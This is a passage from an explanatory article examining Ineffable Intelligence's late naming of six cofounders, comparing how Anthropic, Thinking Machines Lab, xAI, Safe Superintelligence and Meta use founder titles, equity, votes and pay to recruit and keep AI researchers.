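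The study's results don't transfer easily to a company of Ineffable's size. The researchers measured clicks, and only about 3% of clicks led to a reported investment, or perhaps 6% if half of all investments went unreported. Bernstein described this stage to Zimmerman as a first filter, in which an investor might reduce 1,000 business plans a year to 50 meetings and perhaps two investments. The typical startup in the experiment sought $1.3 million. Ineffable's seed round was nearly 850 times as large, and investors won't learn of its next round from a mass email. The published version, *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (2017), discloses that Laws was AngelList's chief operating officer and that the company ran the test to improve its emails.

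More importantly, none of the emails varied who was called a founder. Their information about the "team" covered the founders' backgrounds, such as a degree from Stanford or a job at Google. Investors may therefore be responding to careers, which a new title doesn't change. The title could still determine whose career an investor sees, since the emails described the careers of founders in particular. If Lightspeed listed all seven cofounders on its portfolio page, for example, it would add Oh's and Czarnecki's records to Silver's. That could matter a good deal to an unknown startup looking for its first meeting, but it would matter much less to Ineffable, whose next investors will study the senior staff anyway.

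### Do companies with more founders raise more money?

Solo founders account for a smaller share of venture capital rounds than of new companies. According to Carta's *Dynamic duos*, they started 36% of new companies in 2025 but raised only 20% of that year's investment rounds. Teams of two also started 36% of new companies, and raised 36% of the rounds.

Timing explains part of that gap. Many companies that raised money in 2025 began years earlier, when solo founders were rarer. *Solo Founders Report 2025* (Walker and Shad, 2025) puts their share of new startups at 23.7% in 2019. It also reports that solo-led companies made up 30% of the startups founded in 2024 but received 14.7% of the cash raised in priced share rounds that year. This comparison has the same timing problem, because the companies that raised money in 2024 include ones founded earlier.

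Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2025* (2025) makes a fairer comparison by following companies founded in a single year. Solo founders started 35% of all companies incorporated in 2024, but only 17% of those that also closed a venture round by the end of that year. On these figures, a company with one founder was about 40% as likely as one with several to raise venture money that quickly. The ratio is rough, because Carta later gave the solo share for 2024 as 31%.

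It doesn't follow that a company can raise more money by naming more cofounders. Some people who start alone want a small business and never look for venture capital. Others may have failed to persuade anyone to join because their idea was poor. A cofounder who is there from the start also usually brings skills, contacts and months of badly paid work. Giving the title to someone the company would have hired anyway adds none of these.

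The AngelList study shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Bernstein and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the emails that AngelList would have sent without an experiment. Team information then appeared to raise clicks by 4.6 percentage points, more than twice the effect in the randomised data, probably because startups with impressive founders also tended to have attractive ideas. Carta's figures involve no randomisation, so they could exaggerate the value of having cofounders in the same way, by an unknown amount.

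*VCs Don't Like Solo Founders but Should They* (Walker, 2025) reports that solo founders who get funded raise rounds in line with those of teams. Investors may hesitate over a lone founder only at the beginning, or only unusually strong solo founders may get funded. Either way, Ineffable passed that point in April, when its investors funded it as one man's company.

Investors may also be wrong to prefer teams. In *Venture Investors Take Note*, Greenberg and Mollick followed ventures that had raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter between 2009 and 2015. For-profit ventures with one founder were about 2.5 times as likely to survive as those with several, and they earned more revenue. The sample left out everyone who failed at crowdfunding, including any solo founders who failed because they lacked a partner. Survival is also different from the sale or stock market listing that Hall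 and Howell counted as success, since a small business can survive for decades without interesting venture capitalists.

Late-named cofounders could distort this research. Hall and Howell used Crunchbase and LinkedIn to identify each company's founders. A researcher who did the same for Ineffable now might record a company with seven founders that raised $1.1 billion, although its investors described only one founder at the time. If successful companies are more likely to add cofounders later, teams will appear better at raising money even if investors don't care how many founders there are. No one has published an estimate of how often this happens.

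### What investors can check for themselves

Investors have good reason to look past the title, because founders often leave. Carta found that between 25% and 35% of two-founder teams formed from 2016 to 2021 split up within five years. For companies formed from 2016 to 2018, the figure passed 40% within eight years. In *What Seed Looks Like Now* (2026), its notes on Carta's data, the North Carolina entrepreneurs' organisation CED therefore advises founders to settle early on vesting, separation terms and who owns the intellectual property.

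| What an investor wants to know | Where the answer is | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person own a founder's share? | Share register and option agreements | Shareholders yes, after a delay; options mostly no |
| What would they lose by leaving? | Vesting terms | Usually no |
| Can they influence major decisions? | Board seats and voting agreements | Directors yes; private agreements no |
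| Does the company own what they invent? | Assignment of inventions | No |

Vesting terms are particularly useful because they include the date a person starts to earn their shares. If Apps's vesting began in February 2026, the company was treating him as an early member of the team long before it told the press. A September start would make his title harder to justify, although a notice period at his old job might explain the delay. An investor can easily ask for the date, while outsiders have to guess it from LinkedIn.

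An assignment of inventions transfers a person's rights in their work to the company. Under British patent law, an employer generally owns what employees invent in their normal duties, so Ineffable would own most of what the six invent there even without an assignment. Earlier work, done as a friend or an unpaid adviser, may still belong to the person who did it or to a previous employer. If, hypothetically, one of the former DeepMind researchers had helped design Ineffable's algorithms while still at DeepMind, they would have a strong claim to the title of cofounder, but an investor's lawyer would ask whether Google owned the design. No such dispute is known at Ineffable, but a careful investor would ask about it because the title suggests early involvement.

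### How a title loses information

Readers who can't see these documents rely on what "cofounder" usually means. Suppose 110 people in an industry call themselves cofounders, of whom 100 were there when their companies began and 10 received the title later. A reader who assumes that any given cofounder was there at the start will be right about 91% of the time.

Now suppose companies give the title to 100 later arrivals instead of 10. The 100 original founders would then be only half of the people with the title, so a reader who assumes that someone with the title is an original founder would be right 50% of the time. With 300 later arrivals, the reader would be right only 25% of the time.

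These numbers are invented, as nobody has counted the late-named cofounders at AI companies. In the example, "cofounder" loses its value as evidence even though nobody lies about a date. This also hurts the original founders, because readers can no longer tell them from the rest without looking up the history. If companies gave the title only to people who run a major part of the business, readers could learn to treat it as a sign of seniority. But while some companies use it for seniority and others for history, readers can't tell which is meant.

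Adding the date each person joined would solve most of the problem. "Cofounder, joined March 2026" is accurate and lets readers decide how much the title means. None of the coverage of Ineffable gave these dates for the six cofounders.

### How the story travelled

In January, Kahn reported in Fortune that Silver had left DeepMind to found "his own AI startup". In September, Kahn put "cofounders" in quotation marks in both the headline and the first sentence, which warned readers that the word might not have its usual meaning. The photo caption, which mentions seven cofounders, and most of the article use the word without quotation marks. Further down, in a paragraph about Rose, Kahn gives readers the facts they need to question the title but doesn't draw the conclusion.

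The Next Web's opening sentence describes the six as people who did not found the company. Yet its headline reads "Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports", with no quotation marks around "cofounders". Someone who saw only that headline would have learned that, according to Fortune, there were six new cofounders, but would have missed Fortune's reservation about the word and The Next Web's objection to it. It contradicts the article, though whoever wrote the headline may just have been describing what the company had announced.

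The news reached Chinese readers about 14 hours after Kahn's article appeared. CFi.CN's headline, *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (2026), says roughly that six DeepMind "generals" are joining an AI laboratory. That is wrong about Laterre and Gorham, and misleading about Czarnecki, who seems to have come from Fundamental. The article correctly lists four people from DeepMind, one from InstaDeep and one from Flying Fish, and keeps the quotation marks around "cofounders".

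CFi.CN's headline doesn't mention cofounders or Ineffable. It wrongly describes all six people as coming from DeepMind, the famous name, which makes DeepMind's losses look larger and the new team more uniform than they are. A reader who remembered only the headline would be more misinformed about where the six came from than about whether they were founders.

"Six cofounders" is still a stronger headline than "six senior hires". Companies often hire senior people, but they normally get their founders only once, so six more after ten months is surprising. The word "cofounders" also saves an editor from explaining six different jobs, such as leading "mission acceleration". It presents a researcher, a project manager and a former investor as one group, which suits a photograph of seven people. The title also led to a second story when The Next Web objected to it. The Next Web would have had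 little reason to object if Ineffable had announced a new head of research engineering.

Readers can't tell from the extra coverage why Ineffable used the word "cofounder." Silver may sincerely think of the six as cofounders, some of them may have asked for the title, or someone at the company may have considered how it would affect headlines.

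## How do other AI companies use titles, equity and pay to recruit?

Large groups of founders are common in AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has seven cofounders, as Ineffable now does, and Elon Musk started xAI with eleven other people. But the benefits of being a cofounder vary widely. Anthropic's seven own nearly equal stakes and jointly control a majority of the ordinary shareholder votes, whereas all eleven of Musk's cofounders had left xAI within three years.

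| Company | Who is called a cofounder | When they were named | Ownership or power | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver and six others | Silver from the start; the six in September 2026, after the seed round | Silver probably owns most of the shares; the six's stakes are unpublished | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Anthropic | Seven people, and sometimes an eighth, Ben Mann | The chief executive gave the number as seven in 2024 | About 240 million shares each and an equal say over 50.1% of ordinary votes | None of the seven |
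| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati and several others | During its first year, 2025 | Stakes unpublished | Andrew Tulloch, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Lilian Weng |
| xAI | Musk and eleven others | At its launch in July 2023 | Stakes of the eleven unpublished | All eleven, by the end of March 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy | At its launch in June 2024 | Stakes unpublished | Gross |

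These companies differ greatly in age, and Ineffable's six have had only three months in public in which to quit.

### Anthropic's equal founders

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. To do this, an American company must give investors a disclosure document called Form S-1. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so carelessly calling someone a founder is riskier there than on LinkedIn. The first page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei as "Chief Executive Officer and Co-Founder" and his sister Daniela as "President and Co-Founder". The other five cofounders are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

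Anthropic's seven cofounders each held between 231 million and 244 million shares before the listing, or 1.4% to 1.5% of the company, according to Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. Each also had 2,185,400 options ready to exercise and 639,500 restricted stock units (promises of shares that arrive as they vest) due soon after the listing. Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant, told Gerut that giving every founder the same amount of equity is unusual. Carta's figures on new startups support this.

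Anthropic also pays its seven cofounders equally. It had to publish figures only for the Amodeis, the two cofounders it counts as executive officers. Each earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025 and has earned $1.4 million a year since July 2026. The other five have titles such as chief compute officer and chief science officer. Their matching options suggest they received the same awards, which fits Anthropic's statement that "Each co-founder is paid equal compensation."

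Together the seven owned about 10% of Anthropic, but they have a much larger share of the votes. They are the members of a company called Founder LLC, which holds Anthropic's only Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder business, however many new shares Anthropic issues, but no right to any money.

Each of the seven cofounders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to use the share. Any four can therefore outvote every public shareholder, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If there is no majority, the 50.1% is split in the same proportions as the public's votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The public then effectively decides. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have been in Founder LLC for 90 days.

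Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the general shareholder vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. Four founders who agree can therefore choose three directors and decide most other shareholder votes, but they can't replace the majority of the board.

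Founders of technology companies often keep control after a listing. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Usually the founders hold shares with extra votes, and their power shrinks as they sell. Anthropic instead tied the power to membership of a named group of seven, so a member could give away 98% of their shares and keep an equal say. This could matter because all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, though the pledges aren't legally binding.

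Nobody has reported anything similar at Ineffable, where Silver probably controls the votes by himself.

### From the October filing to the November listing

Anthropic left the share price blank in October, proposed $70 to $78 in an amended filing on 10 November, and finally set it at $83. Trading began on 19 November. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold. Zinner found in the final prospectus that the amendments had not changed the founders' 50.1%.

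Each of Anthropic's seven cofounders sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). At $74, the middle of the November price range, those shares would have been worth almost exactly $250 million, so the cofounders seem to have agreed on an equal sum of cash and then calculated how many shares to sell. Dario Amodei sold about 1.4% of his holding.

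After the listing, each of the seven still had between 237 million and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at $85 a share (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). Other reports differ by a few million shares, perhaps because they treat options and unvested stock differently.

The founders also had different rules from other insiders on when they could sell. They sold to the banks running the offering, at $83 a share, before public trading began. Other insiders, including employees, could sell 10% of their restricted shares on the open market from the first trade, which was at $111.50. An employee who sold at that price received about a third more per share than the founders. The founders must wait until about 180 days after the listing to sell another 29%.

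### The cofounder without a vote

Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, but he is not one of its seven cofounders. In a footnote on page 248 of the S-1, Anthropic described him as "often referred to as a co-founder". It added that he would have no part in deciding how the founders' share votes, and that its other references to cofounders don't include him.

Anthropic has been inconsistent about whether Ben Mann is a cofounder, as *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) shows from reporting by the San Francisco Standard. In 2024 Dario Amodei said there were seven cofounders, and a company video that December featured seven. On 14 October 2026, twelve days before it filed the S-1, Anthropic called him "cofounder Ben Mann" when it opened its Singapore office. A spokesperson told the Standard that his role hadn't changed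 and that "It's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

Mann's position is the reverse of the one The Next Web describes for Ineffable's six. He was there at the beginning, which is usually why someone is called a founder, but he has none of the founders' special voting power. Nobody has publicly explained why. He may still be very rich, since anyone who joined Anthropic in 2021 probably received a lot of cheap equity.

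Anthropic could use the word "founder" loosely in a press release because no voting rights depended on it there. Its S-1 needed a precise list because the people on it would control most of the votes. Those seven can also name successors in a confidential ranking, so a later recruit could conceivably inherit a founder's vote without being called a founder. A researcher offered the title by Ineffable has reason to ask whether any of the company's legal documents define a founder, and whether the definition includes them.

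### Thinking Machines Lab and its departing cofounders

Mira Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 and raised about $2 billion that July. The round valued the company at about $12 billion, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. The company had cofounders, including Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and also a "founding team" of researchers and engineers, which included Sam Schoenholz.

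In January 2026, OpenAI announced that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were returning. Metz and Schoenholz now report to Zoph. Metz had a grander title than Schoenholz at Thinking Machines, but they left at the same time and joined OpenAI at the same level. Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reported to be leaving the next day.

Accounts of Zoph's exit conflict. Murati told her staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to the technology publication Core Memory. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, wrote in a memo to her own staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, that Murati had fired him on the Wednesday, and that OpenAI didn't share Murati's concerns. On either account, being a cofounder didn't keep Zoph at the company.

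Murati replaced Zoph as chief technology officer with Soumith Chintala, one of the creators of the widely used AI software PyTorch. When a senior cofounder leaves, the successor ordinarily takes over the job, while the person who left keeps the credit for starting the company.

Andrew Tulloch, another cofounder, had already gone to Meta in late 2025. Lilian Weng left in July 2026 and rejoined OpenAI. At least four cofounders had therefore left within about a year of the seed round. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* reports that Weng "stepped down as a cofounder", which makes sense only if "cofounder" is a senior rank that someone can resign. Ineffable seems to use the title the same way.

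The cofounder title may not have made much difference to base salary at Thinking Machines either. Business Insider reported in 2025, from US visa filings, that the company paid some technical staff base salaries of $450,000 or $500,000, and that a person listed as a cofounder received $450,000. But visa filings leave out shares and bonuses, and a cofounder would normally expect to get more equity.

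Kahn and Goldman attribute the January departures mainly to money. A neolab can offer its founding team equity that might be worth billions, but it can't pay many people as much cash as the established companies do. Its shares are also riskier and harder to sell. Google and Meta have given AI researchers large stock awards that vest quickly and can be sold, sometimes within months. OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing stock market listings at the time, and Anthropic has since listed.

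A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise", and that some people had received "insane packages" to return. The researcher also mentioned earlier frustration about the company's product plans, which had since eased, and suspected that Simo also wanted to disrupt its fundraising. One anonymous source from outside the company is weak evidence of what Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz wanted, but the account is at least consistent with their leaving titles or founding status for a company where they had neither.

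Computing power may also have mattered. Neolabs can use most of their chips for research because they have few customers to serve, but chipmakers serve the established companies first because they buy so many chips. Ineffable's agreement with Google Cloud partly solves this problem. But like Thinking Machines, Ineffable has no product, and its staff can't readily sell their shares.

### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

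Musk introduced xAI in July 2023 with a team of twelve, including himself, and the press has since treated all twelve as cofounders. By mid-February 2026, Kyle Kosic, Christian Szegedy, Igor Babuschkin, Greg Yang, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba had left. Business Insider reported at the end of March that the last of the other five besides Musk had also left.

They left for different reasons. Kosic returned to OpenAI, Babuschkin started an investment firm, and Yang stepped back because of illness. But it is very unlikely that eleven people left one company within three years for purely personal reasons. Musk was rebuilding xAI at the time, after his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026. He hired replacements from outside, including two product leaders from the coding company Cursor, who joined as senior staff with no reported founding title.

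Musk always had most of the power at xAI, and at SpaceX he also has most of the rewards. In the months before its June 2026 listing, SpaceX granted him 1.3 billion restricted shares tied to targets that include a colony on Mars. Gerut, contrasting SpaceX with Anthropic, notes that nobody else at SpaceX has rewards close to his. The departed xAI cofounders may still have done well, because xAI's shareholders received SpaceX stock when the companies merged.

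Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024. The following year Daniel Gross, its chief executive and one of its three original cofounders, left for Meta. Sutskever, another cofounder, took over as chief executive, so the company filled its most senior job without adding a founder.

### Did the title keep people?

Anthropic and xAI both recognised a large group of cofounders well before any dispute about late naming. All seven of Anthropic's cofounders have stayed for nearly six years, while all of xAI's except Musk left in under three. The title therefore can't be what determined whether they stayed.

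Several other differences could explain it. Anthropic's founders have equal stakes and equal votes, whereas xAI's worked for one dominant owner. Most of Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI together. Their shares have since become worth billions, and they have more to lose by leaving. The Amodeis, for example, received restricted stock units in 2026 that vest quarterly over several years, but only while they remain at the company. There are too few companies to compare to know which of these differences mattered most.

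Axios offers four reasons why AI founders leave more readily than earlier technology founders did. Many are researchers who never particularly wanted to run a business. The leading labs are building such similar things that moving to a rival can feel like continuing the same work. AI companies are comparatively easy to start, so founders may not have gone through the years of hardship that would make them want to see the company through. Unvested shares also give founders little reason to stay when almost every other AI startup looks just as likely to make them rich.

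The third reason applies especially to people who become cofounders late. If some of Ineffable's six arrived after April, they have less past effort to abandon. The second reason applies less well to Ineffable, because Silver's method differs from that of the big labs. A researcher who wants to train agents without human data can't do exactly the same work at OpenAI, although Sutton's new lab or Reflection AI might offer similar work.

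Axios also blames secondary sales. In October 2025 it had suggested that investors should demand stricter terms to keep founders in place, but founders instead gained more opportunities to sell. The explanation is plausible because founders who sell shares have less need for the company to do well, and someone with $20 million in the bank can afford to walk away from unvested shares that might never be worth anything. But selling vested shares doesn't reduce what a founder would forfeit by leaving, since founders who leave normally keep those shares anyway.

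Axios doesn't say how many founders sold shares and then left, or suggest that Weng was one of them. Researchers who aren't founders can also get cash early through secondary sales. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI let current and former staff sell about $6.6 billion of shares.

Meta is the clearest reported example of a company using a title to keep a researcher. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, as chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence lab. Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had "co-founded the new lab". The Financial Times later reported that Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI within days of joining Meta, that he had signed the paperwork to do so, and that Meta gave him the title shortly afterwards.

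If that report is right, the title probably helped persuade Zhao to stay, though he may have cared more about the authority over the lab's research that came with it. The word "co-founded" is the closest match to Ineffable's practice. Zuckerberg gave Zhao a founding credit even though Meta was more than twenty years old and someone who helps to start one of its departments doesn't receive a founder's share of the company.

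### One title for almost everyone

OpenAI and Anthropic do nearly the opposite, giving most of their technical employees the title "member of technical staff". The title can cover both a new engineer and someone who has led the development of a major model. Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, used it decades earlier.

The flat title gives colleagues less reason to argue over rank and makes it harder for a senior researcher to win a debate about an experiment by pointing to a job description. It also makes poaching a little harder, because rivals can't immediately tell from LinkedIn who matters. But the company has no title to offer recruits, and outsiders learn very little from the title of a researcher they haven't heard of.

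People with the same title don't necessarily earn similar amounts. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options with an average strike price of $2.91, and 1.1 billion other shares or rights to shares. At the offering price of $83, the gain on the options would be about $144 billion and the rest would be worth about $91 billion. Thousands of people share this $235 billion total, which is well above the roughly $142 billion that the seven cofounders held together after the listing.

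The website Hill.com estimated that about 600 early Anthropic employees had at least $100 million each after the listing, and that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million. These estimates come from a model and could be quite inaccurate, but if they are roughly right, hundreds of people without a founder's title earned more from Anthropic than most cofounders earn from their own companies. They benefited from joining early, at a low strike price.

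Anthropic's employees will receive Class E shares, which give them votes on a few limited matters but no money. The seven cofounders are excluded from these shares, but one of them, Dario Amodei, has a much more powerful kind of vote.

### What rivals pay

Reports about AI pay often mix annual salaries, the value of shares that take years to vest, and offers that nobody accepted. The table lists these separately.

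| Pay | Amount | Period | How well established it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of each Amodei at Anthropic | $1.4 million | Each year, since July 2026 | From Anthropic's filing (Gerut) |
| Restricted stock units granted to each Amodei in 2026 | About 2.9 million units, worth $244 million at $83 a share | Several years of vesting | Number from the filing; value calculated from the offering price |
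| Base salaries of some Thinking Machines staff | $450,000 to $500,000 | Each year | From visa filings (Business Insider) |
| Average stock pay per OpenAI employee | About $1.5 million | 2025 | Reported (Wall Street Journal) |
| Meta's largest packages for AI researchers | From hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion | Probably totals over several years | Reported (Kahn and Goldman) |
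| Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion | At least six years | Reported (Wall Street Journal); disputed by Meta |

Tulloch's case shows how much the period of a pay package matters. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that he had turned down a Meta package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years if Meta's shares did extremely well. That averages at most $250 million a year, and he might never have received much of it. Meta called the description inaccurate. He joined Meta a few months later, on terms that neither side has published.

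Two months before that report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers of about that size, and that these weren't simply signing bonuses. Altman had an interest in persuading his staff that Meta was buying mercenaries, while Bosworth had to face colleagues who hadn't received such offers.

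Even if these figures are heavily discounted, Ineffable can't match them in cash. The reported maximum for Tulloch alone is more than the $1.1 billion Ineffable raised from all its investors. It could offer shares instead, but a $250 million stake would be nearly 5% of the company at its April valuation, and it couldn't give that much to many people. So it has good reason to offer things Meta can't easily match, such as Silver's research plan, a large say in a small company, and perhaps credit as a cofounder.

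The departures from Thinking Machines suggest that a cofounder title doesn't make up for a large gap in pay. Tulloch had the title and reportedly turned Meta down at first, but he still left within months. His initial refusal also suggests that money isn't everything to these researchers. He may have believed in Murati's company, thought its shares would be worth more, or valued being a cofounder there. Only the last reason would support The Next Web's view of the title, and there is no way to separate it from the other two.

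### Is late naming common?

Most of the comparable companies named their founders at launch or when they announced their first large funding round. Musk presented xAI's team on the day he launched it, and Sutskever named Gross and Levy as cofounders when he launched their company. Periodic Labs, which uses AI to run physical experiments, introduced Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk as its founders when it announced a $300 million seed round in September 2025. Humans&, which aims to build AI that helps people work together, named its founders when it announced $480 million in funding in January 2026.

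The French lab Mistral AI has a label close to the one Rose uses at Ineffable. Besides its three ordinary cofounders, who are researchers and lead the company, it has "cofounding advisers" who helped set it up but don't run it. One of them is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. The title lets Mistral acknowledge the advisers' early help without suggesting that they had the same role as the three cofounders.

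It is harder to tell whether anyone became a cofounder late at Metis Reasoning, Thore Graepel's new lab, because coverage of its launch focused on him. That focus isn't evidence of a late title, since journalists may write mainly about the famous founder even when a company has had several from the start.

Ineffable is therefore unusual among these companies for announcing six cofounders more than four months after its seed round. Its total of seven is not unusual, nor is giving the title to people who run major parts of the business. These companies are a small sample of the industry, the ones that attract the most press. Others may have added founders to their websites and profiles one at a time, which would attract less attention than a group photograph.
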